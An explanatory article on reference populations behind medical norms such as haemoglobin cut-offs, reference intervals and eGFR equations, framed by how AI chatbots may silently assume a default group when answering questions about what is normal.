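# Which reference population an AI silently assumes when it answers

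## How a normal range is made from a group of people

A reference population is the group of people from whom a norm, threshold or typical value comes and to whom it properly applies. Blood tests, growth charts and income statistics have reference populations, and so, more loosely, do rules of good manners. People now ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, about such norms, and often leave out the age, sex or country on which the right answer depends. The model's answer then has to be based on some group, and it may not mention which. Laboratory medicine has worked on the same problem for more than half a century and has the most exact vocabulary for it, so a blood test is a good first example.

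Doctors diagnose anaemia when a person has too little haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. Suppose a test result is 12.3 grams per decilitre (g/dL). The table compares this result with the World Health Organization's (WHO) current cut-offs, from the *Guideline on haemoglobin cutoffs to define anaemia in individuals and populations* (2024). The last column includes WHO's correction for altitude, because people who live higher up have more haemoglobin.

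| Group | Anaemia below (g/dL) | 12.3 g/dL at sea level | Altitude from which 12.3 counts as anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 15–65 years | 13.0 | Mild anaemia | Sea level |
| Non-pregnant women, 15–65 years | 12.0 | No anaemia | 500 m |
| Pregnant women, first trimester | 11.0 | No anaemia | 2,000 m |
| Pregnant women, second trimester | 10.5 | No anaemia | 3,000 m |
| Pregnant women, third trimester | 11.0 | No anaemia | 2,000 m |
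| Children, 6–23 months | 10.5 | No anaemia | 3,000 m |
| Children, 24–59 months | 11.0 | No anaemia | 2,000 m |

At sea level only the man is anaemic. A non-pregnant woman with the same result is 0.3 g/dL above her cut-off, but she falls below it if she lives at 600 metres, where WHO subtracts 0.4 from her result, or smokes ten cigarettes a day, for which it subtracts 0.5. The dip in the second trimester is normal. Plasma, the liquid part of blood, increases during pregnancy and dilutes the haemoglobin, as the *FIGO good practice recommendations on anemia in pregnancy*, from the international federation of obstetricians, explain. There is no row for a man of seventy because WHO's adult cut-offs now stop at 65.

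### From volunteers to two numbers

Most numerical blood tests come with a reference interval, the range that holds the central 95% of results in a defined, usually healthy, reference population. The standard method for making one comes from *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (2010), a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI).

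The laboratory first lists factors other than illness that could change the result, such as medicines, a recent meal, the time of day or posture. It uses this list to write exclusion criteria, which keep some people out of the study, and partitioning criteria, which sort the rest into subgroups, most often by age and sex. Each subgroup may then get its own interval. The same characteristic can be used for either purpose. For example, a general laboratory may exclude pregnant women, while one that serves an obstetric practice may recruit them and sort them by trimester.

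Candidates then fill in a questionnaire and may also have an examination or further tests. CLSI's sample questionnaire covers medication, tobacco, special diets and hazardous chemicals at work, among other things. Those who pass this screening are the reference individuals. CLSI rejects the idea that healthy young adults are the standard for everyone, and accepts reference individuals who resemble the patients the laboratory sees.

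The laboratory takes and handles the group's blood as it would a patient's, plots the results, and looks for errors and outliers. The limits of the normal range are then the 2.5th percentile, which has 2.5% of the results below it, and the 97.5th percentile, which has 2.5% above it. If the results follow a bell curve, these limits lie about 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. Many blood measurements do not follow a bell curve, and CLSI recommends finding the percentiles directly from the ranked results, which requires no assumption about the shape of the curve.

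CLSI asks for at least 120 reference individuals in each subgroup. According to Ozarda, in *Reference intervals* (2016), 39 people are in theory enough to locate the two percentiles, but CLSI asks for 120 so that the laboratory can also calculate how uncertain each limit is. Even with 120 results, each limit depends on only a few people, because 114 results fall in the middle and three at each end (Timbrell, *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, 2024).

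In *Establishing reference intervals for common hematology test parameters from apparently healthy geriatrics*, Harka, Siraj and colleagues (2024) followed this recipe for people aged 60 and over in Asella, a town in the Ethiopian highlands. They expected screening to remove 30% of their volunteers, so they recruited 171 of each sex (120 ÷ 0.7), 342 in all. They excluded 70 and had usable haemoglobin results from 133 men and 130 women. The interval was 12.4 to 17.8 g/dL for men and 12.5 to 16.4 g/dL for women. A result of 12.3 falls just below both, but for a man it is too close to call because the 90% confidence interval around the men's lower limit ran from 12.21 to 12.58.

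Asella lies at about 2,400 metres. WHO's altitude correction would put the cut-off for men there at 14.4 g/dL, which is 2 g/dL above the lower limit of the local interval. The choice of people may explain some of that gap. Harka and colleagues excluded smokers and people with infections, known chronic illness or regular medication, whereas the analysis behind WHO's cut-offs also excluded people with signs of iron deficiency or inflammation. Researchers still disagree about who should count as healthy.

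Few laboratories do all this. CLSI acknowledges it and encourages them to borrow an interval and check it on 20 healthy local people. If no more than two fall outside, the laboratory may adopt the interval; if three or more do, it tries another 20. This check is lenient. An interval that excludes 10% of healthy local people, twice the intended share, will pass in the first round about two times in three, and in one of the two rounds about nine times in ten. The range beside a patient's result may therefore describe people in another country, and a reader can't tell this from the two numbers alone.

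### What follows from the 95%

Because the limits cut off 2.5% at each end, one healthy person in twenty falls outside the interval. If several tests are independent, the chance that a healthy person has all *n* results in range is 0.95ⁿ, which falls as *n* grows. For 20 tests it is about 36%, so about 64% of healthy people get at least one result marked high or low.

Timbrell notes that independence is a generous assumption. For example, haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells take up) rise and fall together. Links like this usually lower the 64% by concentrating the flags in fewer people, but the average stays at one flag per healthy person (20 × 0.05).

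The choice of 95% has no biological basis. El-Khoury (2024), in *Time to Reevaluate the 95% Inclusion Criteria for Defining Reference Intervals?*, traces it to the confidence nineteenth-century astronomers required when they fixed the position of a star. El-Khoury, who directs a hospital chemistry laboratory at Yale, would widen the interval to 99% for some tests that doctors order routinely on people who feel well. Across 20 independent tests, that would cut a healthy person's chance of at least one flagged result from 64% to 18%. Laboratories commonly flag potassium results above roughly 5 millimoles per litre, for example, but if a hospital doesn't act until 5.5, a flag at 5.2 may worry the patient without leading to treatment.

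More ill people fall inside a wider interval, and it takes more volunteers to make. A 95% interval needs at least 39 people, and the same reasoning gives a minimum of 199 for a 99% interval. Timbrell still thinks 95% is probably the best balance, provided that the sample is large and well defined. El-Khoury's case for a wider interval seems stronger for routine screening of healthy people, where false alarms greatly outnumber true ones.

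### Typical, average, ideal, and the point at which to act

Laboratories used to call reference intervals "normal ranges", and many patients and doctors still do. Specialists moved away from the word "normal" after Ralph Gräsbeck and Nils-Erik Saris argued at a 1969 congress for ranges from properly chosen control subjects. "Normal" can mean healthy, common, desirable or harmless, but a reference interval shows only which values are common among the people in the sample. It doesn't show where harm begins, because the study tried to exclude ill people.

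A decision limit is a cut-off, based on health outcomes or expert agreement, at which a diagnosis or action changes. *What's in a number* (Gounden and Moodley, 2025) uses diabetes to show how such limits are set. In 1979 the US National Diabetes Data Group based its criteria on three fairly small studies, which had followed people without diabetic eye disease for three to eight years to see who developed it. In 1997 an expert panel of the American Diabetes Association lowered the fasting glucose limit from 7.8 to 7.0 millimoles per litre. The panel left the limit for the two-hour glucose tolerance test at 11.1 because many large studies had already used that value and a change would have disrupted them. The association puts the top of the normal fasting range at 5.6, while WHO puts it at 6.1, so a fasting glucose of 5.8 is raised by the association's standard but normal by WHO's.

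A test result can also be typical of apparently healthy people and still be beyond the decision limit, the point at which doctors advise a change. In the *Nationwide Multicenter Reference Interval Study for 28 Common Biochemical Analytes in China*, the upper reference limits for total cholesterol, LDL cholesterol, triglycerides and uric acid were all above the decision limits, even after a statistical step to reduce the influence of hidden metabolic disease.

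The average is less useful than either kind of limit for judging one person's result, because half of all healthy people lie below the median by definition. Among the women in Asella, the median haemoglobin was 14.35 g/dL, so a woman at 13.0 g/dL would have been well below the median but comfortably inside the interval for women there.

Doctors use WHO's haemoglobin cut-offs as decision limits. WHO would have preferred to derive them from symptoms and other outcomes, but it could not do so for every age group and stage of pregnancy, so it used the 5th percentile of healthy people. That puts one healthy person in twenty below the cut-off, compared with one in forty below the lower limit of an ordinary reference interval. WHO accepted the extra false alarms to catch more people with an underlying condition. For men, the data pointed towards a cut-off of 13.5 g/dL, but the expert group kept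 it at 13.0, citing the limited evidence and the risk of setting off iron supplementation programmes for men.

### Questions that leave the group out

A laboratory normally has the patient's age and sex on the request form and can print the matching interval, but a chat message often contains neither. "Is a haemoglobin of 12.3 normal?" is an underspecified question, meaning that it leaves out a fact the right answer depends on. Suppose a model replies that 12.3 is slightly low because the normal range starts at 13. That answer fits adult men. They are its silent default, the group an answer fits when neither the question nor the answer names one. If the model had given the same figure but begun with "for adult men", a woman reading the reply would have known to look further.

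The term describes only the text of the answer, not the model's internal processing. Not every silent default is harmful. At sea level, a haemoglobin of 9 g/dL is moderate anaemia for every group in the table above, and 14 g/dL is not anaemia for any of them. The missing group affects whether a result counts as anaemia only from 10.5 to just under 13.0 g/dL, a range that includes 12.3.

The population that a figure describes may also differ from the person asking. The assumed user is the kind of person the model treats as asking the question. Suppose a father types, "My baby's pulse is 130, is that normal?" The reference population is infants, for whom 130 beats a minute is ordinary, but the user is a grown man, for whom 130 at rest would be fast. The model might alarm him by applying the adult range of 60 to 100, which is a mistake about the reference population. Or it might give the correct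 infant range but then reassure him that many new mothers worry about this, which is a mistake about the assumed user. An audit that records only one of the two will miss the other kind of error.

The user and the person whose blood was tested are easy to confuse because most people who ask about a blood result are presumably asking about their own. In those cases, a clue to the user's age or sex is also a clue to the right interval. The clue misleads when the user is a parent asking about a child, a nurse asking about a patient, or a student working on a textbook exercise.

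### Norms outside medicine

Legal thresholds similarly depend on a group, but legislatures choose them instead of deriving them from measurements, so they resemble decision limits more than reference intervals. The minimum age for buying alcohol is 21 in the United States, 20 in Japan and 18 in the United Kingdom. The law that applies depends on where a person is, so a 19-year-old British student can buy a beer in London but not in Boston.

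A "typical income" is also a statistic, and it means little without a country and a year. It also depends on whether it describes individuals or households, and whether it is the median or the mean, which a few very high earners can pull upwards. Manners have the least clearly defined reference group. Restaurant staff in the United States expect a tip, while in Japan a tip can cause embarrassment. Tipping rules are not based on a recruited sample of 120 reference individuals, and the group they apply to may be a country, a region, a generation or a social class.

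One broad candidate for the silent default is the population of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies, which supply most research subjects. The behavioural scientists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced the term in 2010, mainly for psychology, but laboratory medicine has a similar history. The cut-offs that WHO proposed in 1968 came from five studies in Europe and North America, of people with mostly European ancestry. The analysis for the 2024 guideline drew on a wider range of countries, including China, Ecuador and Bangladesh, but still mainly on higher-income settings. Gounden and Moodley report that many laboratories elsewhere rely on American and European intervals. They also describe a review of 80 African studies published since 2010, which covered 20 countries, though nearly a third of the studies came from Ethiopia.

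A figure from a WEIRD sample may still apply to other populations. Ozarda describes a comparison of three liver enzymes in people from Italy, China, Turkey and the Nordic countries. A single interval looked workable for everyone for two of the enzymes, but the populations differed too much on the third.

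## Measuring whether groups differ enough to need separate values

Almost any two large groups of people differ slightly in almost any blood test. Giving each group its own reference interval, called partitioning, is worthwhile only if the difference changes how doctors would read a fair number of results. The same reasoning applies to a language model's answers. A model that ignores sex will mislead more people about haemoglobin than about sodium, so an auditor should put more effort into checking haemoglobin.

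### The Harris and Boyd test

Harris and Boyd proposed their test in 1990, and CLSI later built it into its guideline. It starts with an ordinary statistic, z, which is the difference between two subgroup means divided by the standard error of that difference:

z = |mean₁ − mean₂| ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s is each subgroup's standard deviation and n is its number of people. The standard error shrinks as n grows, so in a big enough study even a tiny difference produces a large z. Harris and Boyd therefore made the critical value rise with the size of the sample:

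critical value = 3 × √(average subgroup size ÷ 120)

The laboratory makes separate intervals if z is larger than the critical value, which is 3 for subgroups of 120 and 6 for subgroups of 480.

Suppose 120 healthy women have a mean haemoglobin of 13.5 g/dL, 120 healthy men have a mean of 15.0 g/dL, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1.0 g/dL. The standard error is √(1/120 + 1/120), or about 0.129, so z is 1.5 ÷ 0.129, or about 11.6. That is far above the threshold of 3, so women and men need separate intervals.

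The sample size cancels out of this comparison. Ichihara and Boyd (2010) point out in *An appraisal of statistical procedures used in derivation of reference intervals* that, for subgroups of equal size and spread, the test is whether the means are more than 0.387 standard deviations apart. The means in the haemoglobin example are 1.5 standard deviations apart. Harris and Boyd later suggested a factor of 5 instead of 3, which raises the threshold to 0.645.

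In a close case, the choice of factor or an error in the formula can decide whether two groups get separate intervals. Cho, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Reference intervals for intact FGF 23 in healthy Korean adults*, measured a bone hormone that regulates phosphate in 193 men and 193 women. They found a z of 5.17, below their critical value of 5.38, and kept one interval for both sexes. However, they had calculated the critical value by dividing the combined size of the two groups by 120, when the formula uses the average size. The standard formula gives a critical value of 3.80, so the sexes should have separate intervals. Using the later factor of 5 raises the critical value to 6.34, which would support a single interval.

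Harris and Boyd also recommended that laboratories separate two subgroups if one's standard deviation is more than 1.5 times the other's, even if their means are equal. Suppose two equally large groups have the same mean but standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.5. Their z is zero, yet about 9% of the more variable group would fall outside a shared interval, compared with only 1% of the other.

### The Lahti criteria

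Ari Lahti, Per Hyltoft Petersen and James Boyd, who co-authored the older test, developed an alternative that does not compare means. In *Partitioning biochemical reference data into subgroups*, Lahti explains that means are a poor guide because groups with different means can have the same reference limits, and groups with the same mean can have different limits.

The laboratory makes one shared interval from everyone's results and calculates what share of each subgroup falls outside each limit. Ideally, each share is 2.5%. The Nordic study *NORIP Reference intervals* (2003) kept a shared interval only if every share was above 0.9% and below 4.1%. These cutoffs are linked because the shares in two equally large groups must average 2.5%, so when one is 4.1%, the other is 0.9%.

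In the haemoglobin example, the shared interval runs from about 11.85 to 16.65 g/dL. About 5% of women and 0.1% of men fall below it, and both percentages justify separate intervals. For two groups of equal size with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, the Lahti threshold is a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations between the means. This is close to Harris and Boyd's later threshold but well above their original one. The Korean men and women were about 0.53 standard deviations apart on the transformed scale, which helps explain why the conclusion about whether they need separate intervals changes so easily.

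The method's weakness is that it relies on the ends of the distribution, where there are few people. In a subgroup of 120, 0.9% is one person and 4.1% is five. Ichihara and Boyd consider the method unsuitable without a large sample, or when there are many subgroups and some are small.

### How many people the wrong interval misclassifies

The next table continues the illustration with the share of healthy people each interval would flag. The last row shows the shares if the laboratory recruited nine men for every woman.

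| Interval used (g/dL) | Women flagged low | Women flagged high | Men flagged low | Men flagged high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's, 13.04–16.96 | 32% | under 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Women's, 11.54–15.46 | 2.5% | 2.5% | under 0.1% | 32% |
| Shared, equal numbers, 11.85–16.65 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Shared, nine men per woman, 12.58–16.92 | 18% | under 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

The figure is 32% because the men's lower limit, 13.04, is 0.46 standard deviations below the women's mean of 13.5, and that share of a bell curve lies below that point.

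The last row shows why the mix of people matters. Its interval excludes the intended 5% of the overall sample, but most women's results have little effect on its lower limit. Lahti and colleagues showed in 2002 that the difference needed to justify partitioning shrinks sharply as subgroup sizes become unequal. They advise laboratories to weight each subgroup by its share of the population.

A shared interval can also miss illness. Suppose a disease lowers every man's haemoglobin by 2 g/dL, to a mean of 13.0. The lower limit for men would detect about 52% of the patients, but the shared limit would detect only about 12%. It would miss a man with 12.3 g/dL, the value in the earlier example.

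Real intervals can also be too narrow or too wide. *First Definition of Reference Intervals of Liver Function Tests in China* compared results from healthy Chinese adults with the limits in the national laboratory guide. For total bilirubin, 15.2% fell outside a limit that should exclude 2.5%. No results fell outside the albumin limit, so it may be too loose to detect some abnormal results.

### Clear differences that hardly matter

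A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small. Suppose a study of 10,000 men and 10,000 women finds means only 0.1 g/dL apart, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Then z is about 7, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a billion. Yet 2.8% of one group and 2.2% of the other would fall below the lower limit of a shared interval. Harris and Boyd's critical value for groups of this size is 27, so under their test the two groups would share one interval.

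In *Genotype-specific reference interval of haptoglobin tests in a Chinese population*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that women averaged 0.92 grams per litre of haptoglobin, a blood protein that binds free haemoglobin, and men averaged 0.83. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but its z value of 4.12 was below the critical value of 6.69 for using separate ranges. Genotype mattered much more. The upper limit was 2.19 for people with one common variant and 1.51 for people with another, so a result of 1.8 could be ordinary or high depending on the patient's genotype, which few patients know.

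Where healthy people barely differ from one another, the Harris and Boyd test can be too sensitive. Haeckel, Wosniok and Arzideh (2016), in *Equivalence limits of reference intervals for partitioning of population data*, calculate that it would separate groups whose sodium differed by about 1 millimole per litre, which they think is too strict for most laboratories. They would compare the reference limits directly and separate groups only when the gap exceeds what measurement error could explain. That threshold is about 2.3 millimoles per litre for the upper sodium limit and about 5 micromoles per litre for creatinine, a waste product used to judge kidney function. The upper creatinine limits are 104 for men and 88 for women, a gap of 16, so men and women need separate intervals.

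All these thresholds are partly conventions. Haeckel and colleagues say they chose their multiplier because it gave plausible results. Ichihara's method compares the variation due to a factor with the variation between individuals. Ichihara lowered its cut-off from 0.4 to 0.3 to match the tests that laboratories already split by sex.

That method does have an advantage when several factors overlap. Ichihara and Boyd describe 420 healthy people among whom women had more immunoglobulin G, a type of antibody, than men. Non-smokers also had more than smokers, and fewer women than men smoked. The sexes did not differ among smokers or among non-smokers, so separate intervals for men and women would have used sex as a stand-in for smoking. The next section considers whether race or ethnicity is a similar stand-in.

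Partitioning also requires more data, because each subgroup needs its own sample. With 120 people, the uncertainty around an upper limit is about 0.39 standard deviations either way, as large as the difference between means that justifies partitioning under the original Harris and Boyd test. Ichihara and Boyd recommend at least 400 people per subgroup for intervals that many laboratories will share. Separate intervals for each sex in each of four decades of life would therefore require at least 3,200 people.

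Even a well-supported split may not improve diagnosis. In *Establishing Thyroid Reference Intervals Through Hierarchical Cluster Analysis*, Yılmaz and Kılıç (2026) made age-specific intervals from 5,870 Turkish adults and tested them on 2,297 people in a US health survey, where they did not consistently outperform intervals not split by age. For one hormone, 75% of the US group fell outside the Turkish limits. Yılmaz and Kılıç attribute this to differences between measuring systems, so an interval depends on the instrument as well as the people.

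### Pregnancy and childhood

Pregnancy changes many laboratory test results within weeks. Šupak-Smolčić, Franin and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Intervals for Common Biochemistry and Hematology Parameters in Early Pregnancy*, tested 299 healthy Croatian women between weeks 11 and 14. They compared these women's reference limits with the national ones for non-pregnant women and found clinically relevant differences in 20 of 44 measurements. The upper limit for white blood cells rose from 9.7 to 13.4 billion per litre, and for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, from 5.0 to 17.2 milligrams per litre. A doctor using the non-pregnant limits could suspect an infection in a healthy pregnant woman.

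With creatinine, the risk is instead that an abnormal result looks normal. Its interval fell from 49–90 to 35–65 µmol/L, so a result of 80 is within the ordinary limits but high for early pregnancy. In Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Development of a formula for estimated glomerular filtration rate in pregnant women*, median creatinine fell gradually from 54.3 µmol/L in week 4 to 39.8 in week 22, so even one interval per trimester is a compromise.

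Whether sodium needs a separate interval depends on the criterion used. Šupak-Smolčić and colleagues counted a change as relevant only if it exceeded the normal variation between two tests of the same person, including measurement error. The lower sodium limit fell 2.9%, from 137 to 133 mmol/L, which was below their 3.9% threshold. But the median among these healthy women was about 135, so more than half of them would be flagged as low under the ordinary limit, far more than the Lahti criteria require for a separate interval.

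In children, the right reference interval depends on age and, from puberty, on sex. In *Establishment of reference intervals for 41 serum biochemical analytes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 2,627 healthy children in Shenzhen. They plotted the results against age to look for turning points, and applied the Harris and Boyd test to neighbouring age groups. Of the 41 measurements, 21 changed distinctly with age.

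Alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that growing bone releases, changed especially strongly. Its interval for boys aged 11 to 14 was 123 to 531 units per litre. The Croatian upper limit for non-pregnant women, 119, would flag nearly all of these healthy boys. However, some teenage groups were small. The interval for ages 15 to 17 came from only 14 people, and the 90% confidence interval for its upper limit ran from 169 to 332.

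### Which quantities depend on the group

The table below is a first screen for questions that need a named group. The ratings are judgements based on the published values beside them. Those values come from different laboratories and instruments, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Quantity | Dependence on the group | Published values | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alkaline phosphatase (units/L) | Very strong: age, sex in puberty, pregnancy | Boys 11–14: 123–531; girls 11–14: 77–384; non-pregnant women: 54–119; weeks 11–14 of pregnancy: 34–90 | Liu and colleagues; Šupak-Smolčić and colleagues |
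| Creatinine (µmol/L) | Very strong: age, sex, pregnancy | Age 28 days to under 2 years: 17–35; upper limit for men: 104, for women: 88; weeks 11–14 of pregnancy: 35–65 | Liu and colleagues; Haeckel and colleagues; Šupak-Smolčić and colleagues |
| Resting pulse (beats/minute) | Strong: age | Adults: 60–100; 130 is ordinary in infants | Conventional adult range |
| Haemoglobin (g/dL) | Strong: sex, pregnancy, altitude | Anaemia below 13.0 in men, 12.0 in non-pregnant women and 11.0 in the first trimester; below 14.4 in men at about 2,400 m | WHO |
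| Minimum age for buying alcohol (years) | Strong: country | United States: 21; Japan: 20; United Kingdom: 18 | National laws |
| C-reactive protein (mg/L) | Strong: pregnancy | Upper limit for non-pregnant women: 5.0; weeks 11–14 of pregnancy: 17.2 | Šupak-Smolčić and colleagues |
| Haptoglobin (g/L) | Weak: sex; strong: genotype | Mean for women: 0.92, for men: 0.83; upper limit by genotype: 1.51–2.19 | Lei and colleagues |
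| Sodium (mmol/L) | Near-constant across childhood; shifts in pregnancy | Ages 1–17: 136–144; non-pregnant women: 137–146; weeks 11–14 of pregnancy: 133–139 | Liu and colleagues; Šupak-Smolčić and colleagues |

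## Choosing how broad or narrow the group should be

A laboratory may know a patient's age, sex, ancestry, address and medical history and still have to decide which of them to use. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the answer can depend on which group is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn illustrated it with an invented medical case in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In this case, nine in ten English people fall ill if they live in Madeira, but nine in ten people with tuberculosis get better there. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so his doctor could use the first figure to advise against living in Madeira or the second to recommend it.

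The natural reply is to look up English people with tuberculosis. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, turned this into a rule: use the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. The rule doesn't help if nobody has collected figures for people who are in both groups, and every further detail about Smith makes it more likely that the figures are missing. Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that a group of people who match one person in every respect is empty.

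Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every major theory of probability, and that a probability is always relative to some group. On this view, "the chance that John Smith recovers" and "the normal haemoglobin" are both incomplete until someone names the group. A scope statement does this with a short phrase specifying which group or place an answer applies to.

Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about rules that people apply to thousands of cases. Suppose two hospital models predict which patients will be readmitted, and both look accurate on average. But for one set of 1,000 patients, the first predicts that 30% will return and the second predicts 10%. If 290 return, the second model is wrong about that set, and its makers can correct it. The two models can't keep giving different predictions for large numbers of people while both fit the data, though this doesn't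 show whether a particular patient will return.

The same test works for reference intervals. Researchers can find out what happened to the people whom a broad range and a narrow range classify differently. Few have had the records to do this, which is one reason the disputes below have lasted so long.

### Who counts as healthy

A reference interval describes healthy people, so someone has to decide who counts as healthy. Manrai, Patel and Ioannidis compared three definitions in *In the Era of Precision Medicine and Big Data, Who Is Normal?* (2018), using a US national health survey from 2013–2014. Excluding people with common conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and cancer left 62% of the sample. Keeping only those who rated their own health as excellent left 16%, and keeping only those aged 18 to 40 left 35%. Only 5% of the sample met all three definitions.

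They then used each definition to set upper limits for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two or three months, in separate demographic groups. They counted how many people in the whole survey exceeded at least one group's limit. All three definitions are defensible, but the disease-free one flagged 12% of people, the self-rated one 16% and the young-adult one 27%.

Rappoport, Paik and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Ethnicity-Specific Reference Intervals for Clinical Laboratory Tests from EHR Data*, found a similar effect at a San Francisco hospital system. To select healthy people, they kept only outpatient visits whose diagnosis codes indicated no illness. That left about 11,250 adults from a database of roughly 970,000 patients. The HbA1c limit from this group was 6.1%, while the hospital was using 5.6%. Raising the limit to 6.1% would cut the share of white patients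 above it from 30% to 14%, and of African American patients from 52% to 29%.

This doesn't make 6.1% the better limit. American doctors diagnose prediabetes from 5.7%, so the hospital's figure matches a decision limit.

Narrower groups also create false differences. Manrai and colleagues imagined dividing a population into 300 groups by five races, ten age bands, two sexes and three levels of income and education. They simulated drawing 120 people for each group from a single population, so no real differences existed. Statistically significant differences still appeared almost every time. At the usual 5% threshold, comparing each group with the true population value would give about 15 false positives. A researcher who published only those would seem to have found 15 groups that needed their own reference range.

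### The case for ranges by ethnicity, and its limits

Creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged muscle, provides some of the best evidence for separate ranges. Kalaria, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Age, sex and ethnicity changes in creatine kinase*, analysed results from 58,096 people in the English West Midlands. The upper limit for men was 314 units per litre in the White group, 357 in the Asian group and 757 in the Black group. For women the limits were 170, 188 and 389.

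The UK's national upper limits for creatine kinase, 320 for men and 200 for women, are based on results from White people. Across three sets of patients, these limits flagged between 22.6% and 30.3% of results from Black patients as high, compared with 5.1% to 7.7% from White patients. This can affect treatment because, under English guidelines, doctors shouldn't start a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in someone with persistent unexplained muscle symptoms and a creatine kinase more than five times the upper limit. Under the national limit, 1.8% of Black men had a result that high, compared with 0.45% of White men. With a limit specific to Black men, the figure for Black men fell to 0.7%.

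Kalaria and colleagues used an algorithm to separate healthy results from abnormal ones in data from ordinary patients rather than screened volunteers. They couldn't exclude individual patients who had just exercised hard or had a muscle disease. A higher limit could in principle hide early disease, although they note that most muscle disorders raise the enzyme several-fold.

Differences between groups are common. Rappoport and colleagues made 85 comparisons of healthy people, each covering one test in one sex, and found significant differences between racial and ethnic groups in 48 of them. At the time, doctors adjusted only one of the tests for race. Separate ranges for each group would have moved 2.5% of all measurements from abnormal to normal and 4.5% from normal to abnormal.

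Those moves might not help patients. Rappoport and colleagues give the example of LDL cholesterol, which may run higher in one healthy population because of genes or diet. A given level could still be just as dangerous there. If so, a separate range would reassure people who face the same risk as everyone else.

The difficulty is greater for haemoglobin, because doctors use it to find anaemia, which is treatable. In *Exploring ethnic differences in the distribution of blood test results* (2024), Chen, Barlow and colleagues reviewed 47 studies and rated 21 of them as poor. On average, Black women had 0.73 g/dL less haemoglobin than White women, and Black men had 0.63 g/dL less than White men. Taking 0.73 off WHO's cut-off for non-pregnant women would lower it from 12.0 to about 11.3 g/dL, so a Black woman with 11.5 would no longer count as anaemic.

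A lower cut-off could treat a shortage of iron as normal, because some of the gap may not be harmless. More, Lorde and colleagues (2025), in *Extended Roles in Healthcare Delivery*, attribute only about a third of it to benign genetic conditions such as alpha-thalassaemia trait, and think that iron status and environment may contribute to the rest. Among women, the gap was also larger in American studies (0.84 g/dL) than in South African ones (0.45 g/dL), which would be odd for a fixed biological difference between Black and White people.

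The same ethnic label can mean different things in different countries. In the United States, "Asian" covers people of Indian, Chinese, Korean, Vietnamese and Filipino descent, among others, while in the UK it mostly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi descent. An "Asian" range from one country may therefore be wrong in the other. Even within one country, a label can combine rather different people. In the West Midlands data, median creatine kinase was 151 in Black Caribbean women and 114 in Black African women, but Kalaria and colleagues put both in the same group. They had too few people of mixed ethnicity to calculate a range for them, but the results for these people were closer to those of the parent group with the higher values.

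Some groups don't need a separate reference range. *Influence of Turkish origin on hematology reference intervals in the German population* covers 1.3 million blood-count results from 167,294 patients and uses an algorithm to identify Turkish origin from names. The reference limits of Turkish and non-Turkish patients overlapped in all but five of 144 subgroups, and the study concludes that shared ranges are appropriate.

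### Kidney function without race

The best-documented change is to the equations for estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the standard measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, which comes largely from muscle. A muscular person has more creatinine than a slight person with equally good kidneys, so the equations use age and sex as rough stand-ins for muscle. Until recently, the main American equations also used race.

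For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the 2009 equation was:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, and × 1.159 if he is Black

The 2021 equation has no term for race:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL, the 2009 equation gives an eGFR of 17.3 if he is White and 20.1 if he is Black. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that patients in the United States can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls below 20. The White man could start at once, but the Black man would have to wait until his kidneys got worse. The 2021 equation gives both men 18.5.

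The multiplier was based on statistics from the studies behind the older equation, in which Black participants had, on average, better directly measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* defends the multiplier because an eGFR of 75 from the 2009 equation corresponded to about the same measured function in Black and non-Black people, which is not true of the 2021 equation. The new equation tends to underestimate kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimate it in others. For non-Black people, it is less accurate than the old one, according to the review *CYSTATIN C*. Europe's federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation, but without the multiplier for Black patients.

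A group average was a poor guide to individuals. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that common estimates of kidney function didn't match measured function well. Without the race multiplier, patients reached the transplant threshold sooner. The meaning of "Black" also varied between research groups. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* notes that the American consortium's Black participants were African Americans, while a European consortium recruited in France, Ivory Coast and Congo.

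A second blood test, for cystatin C, removes much of the conflict. Most cells make this protein, and its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race* (2021) reports that a race-free equation combining both substances was more accurate than one using either alone, and that its errors differed less between Black and non-Black people. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, puts the average error of combined equations at −1.8 in both groups, although the estimate for Black participants is uncertain (−6.1 to 2.6).

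An English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026), likewise found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black patients than in White patients. It found no evidence of such a gap for equations that included cystatin C. Race had been a proxy for something that laboratories could measure better another way.

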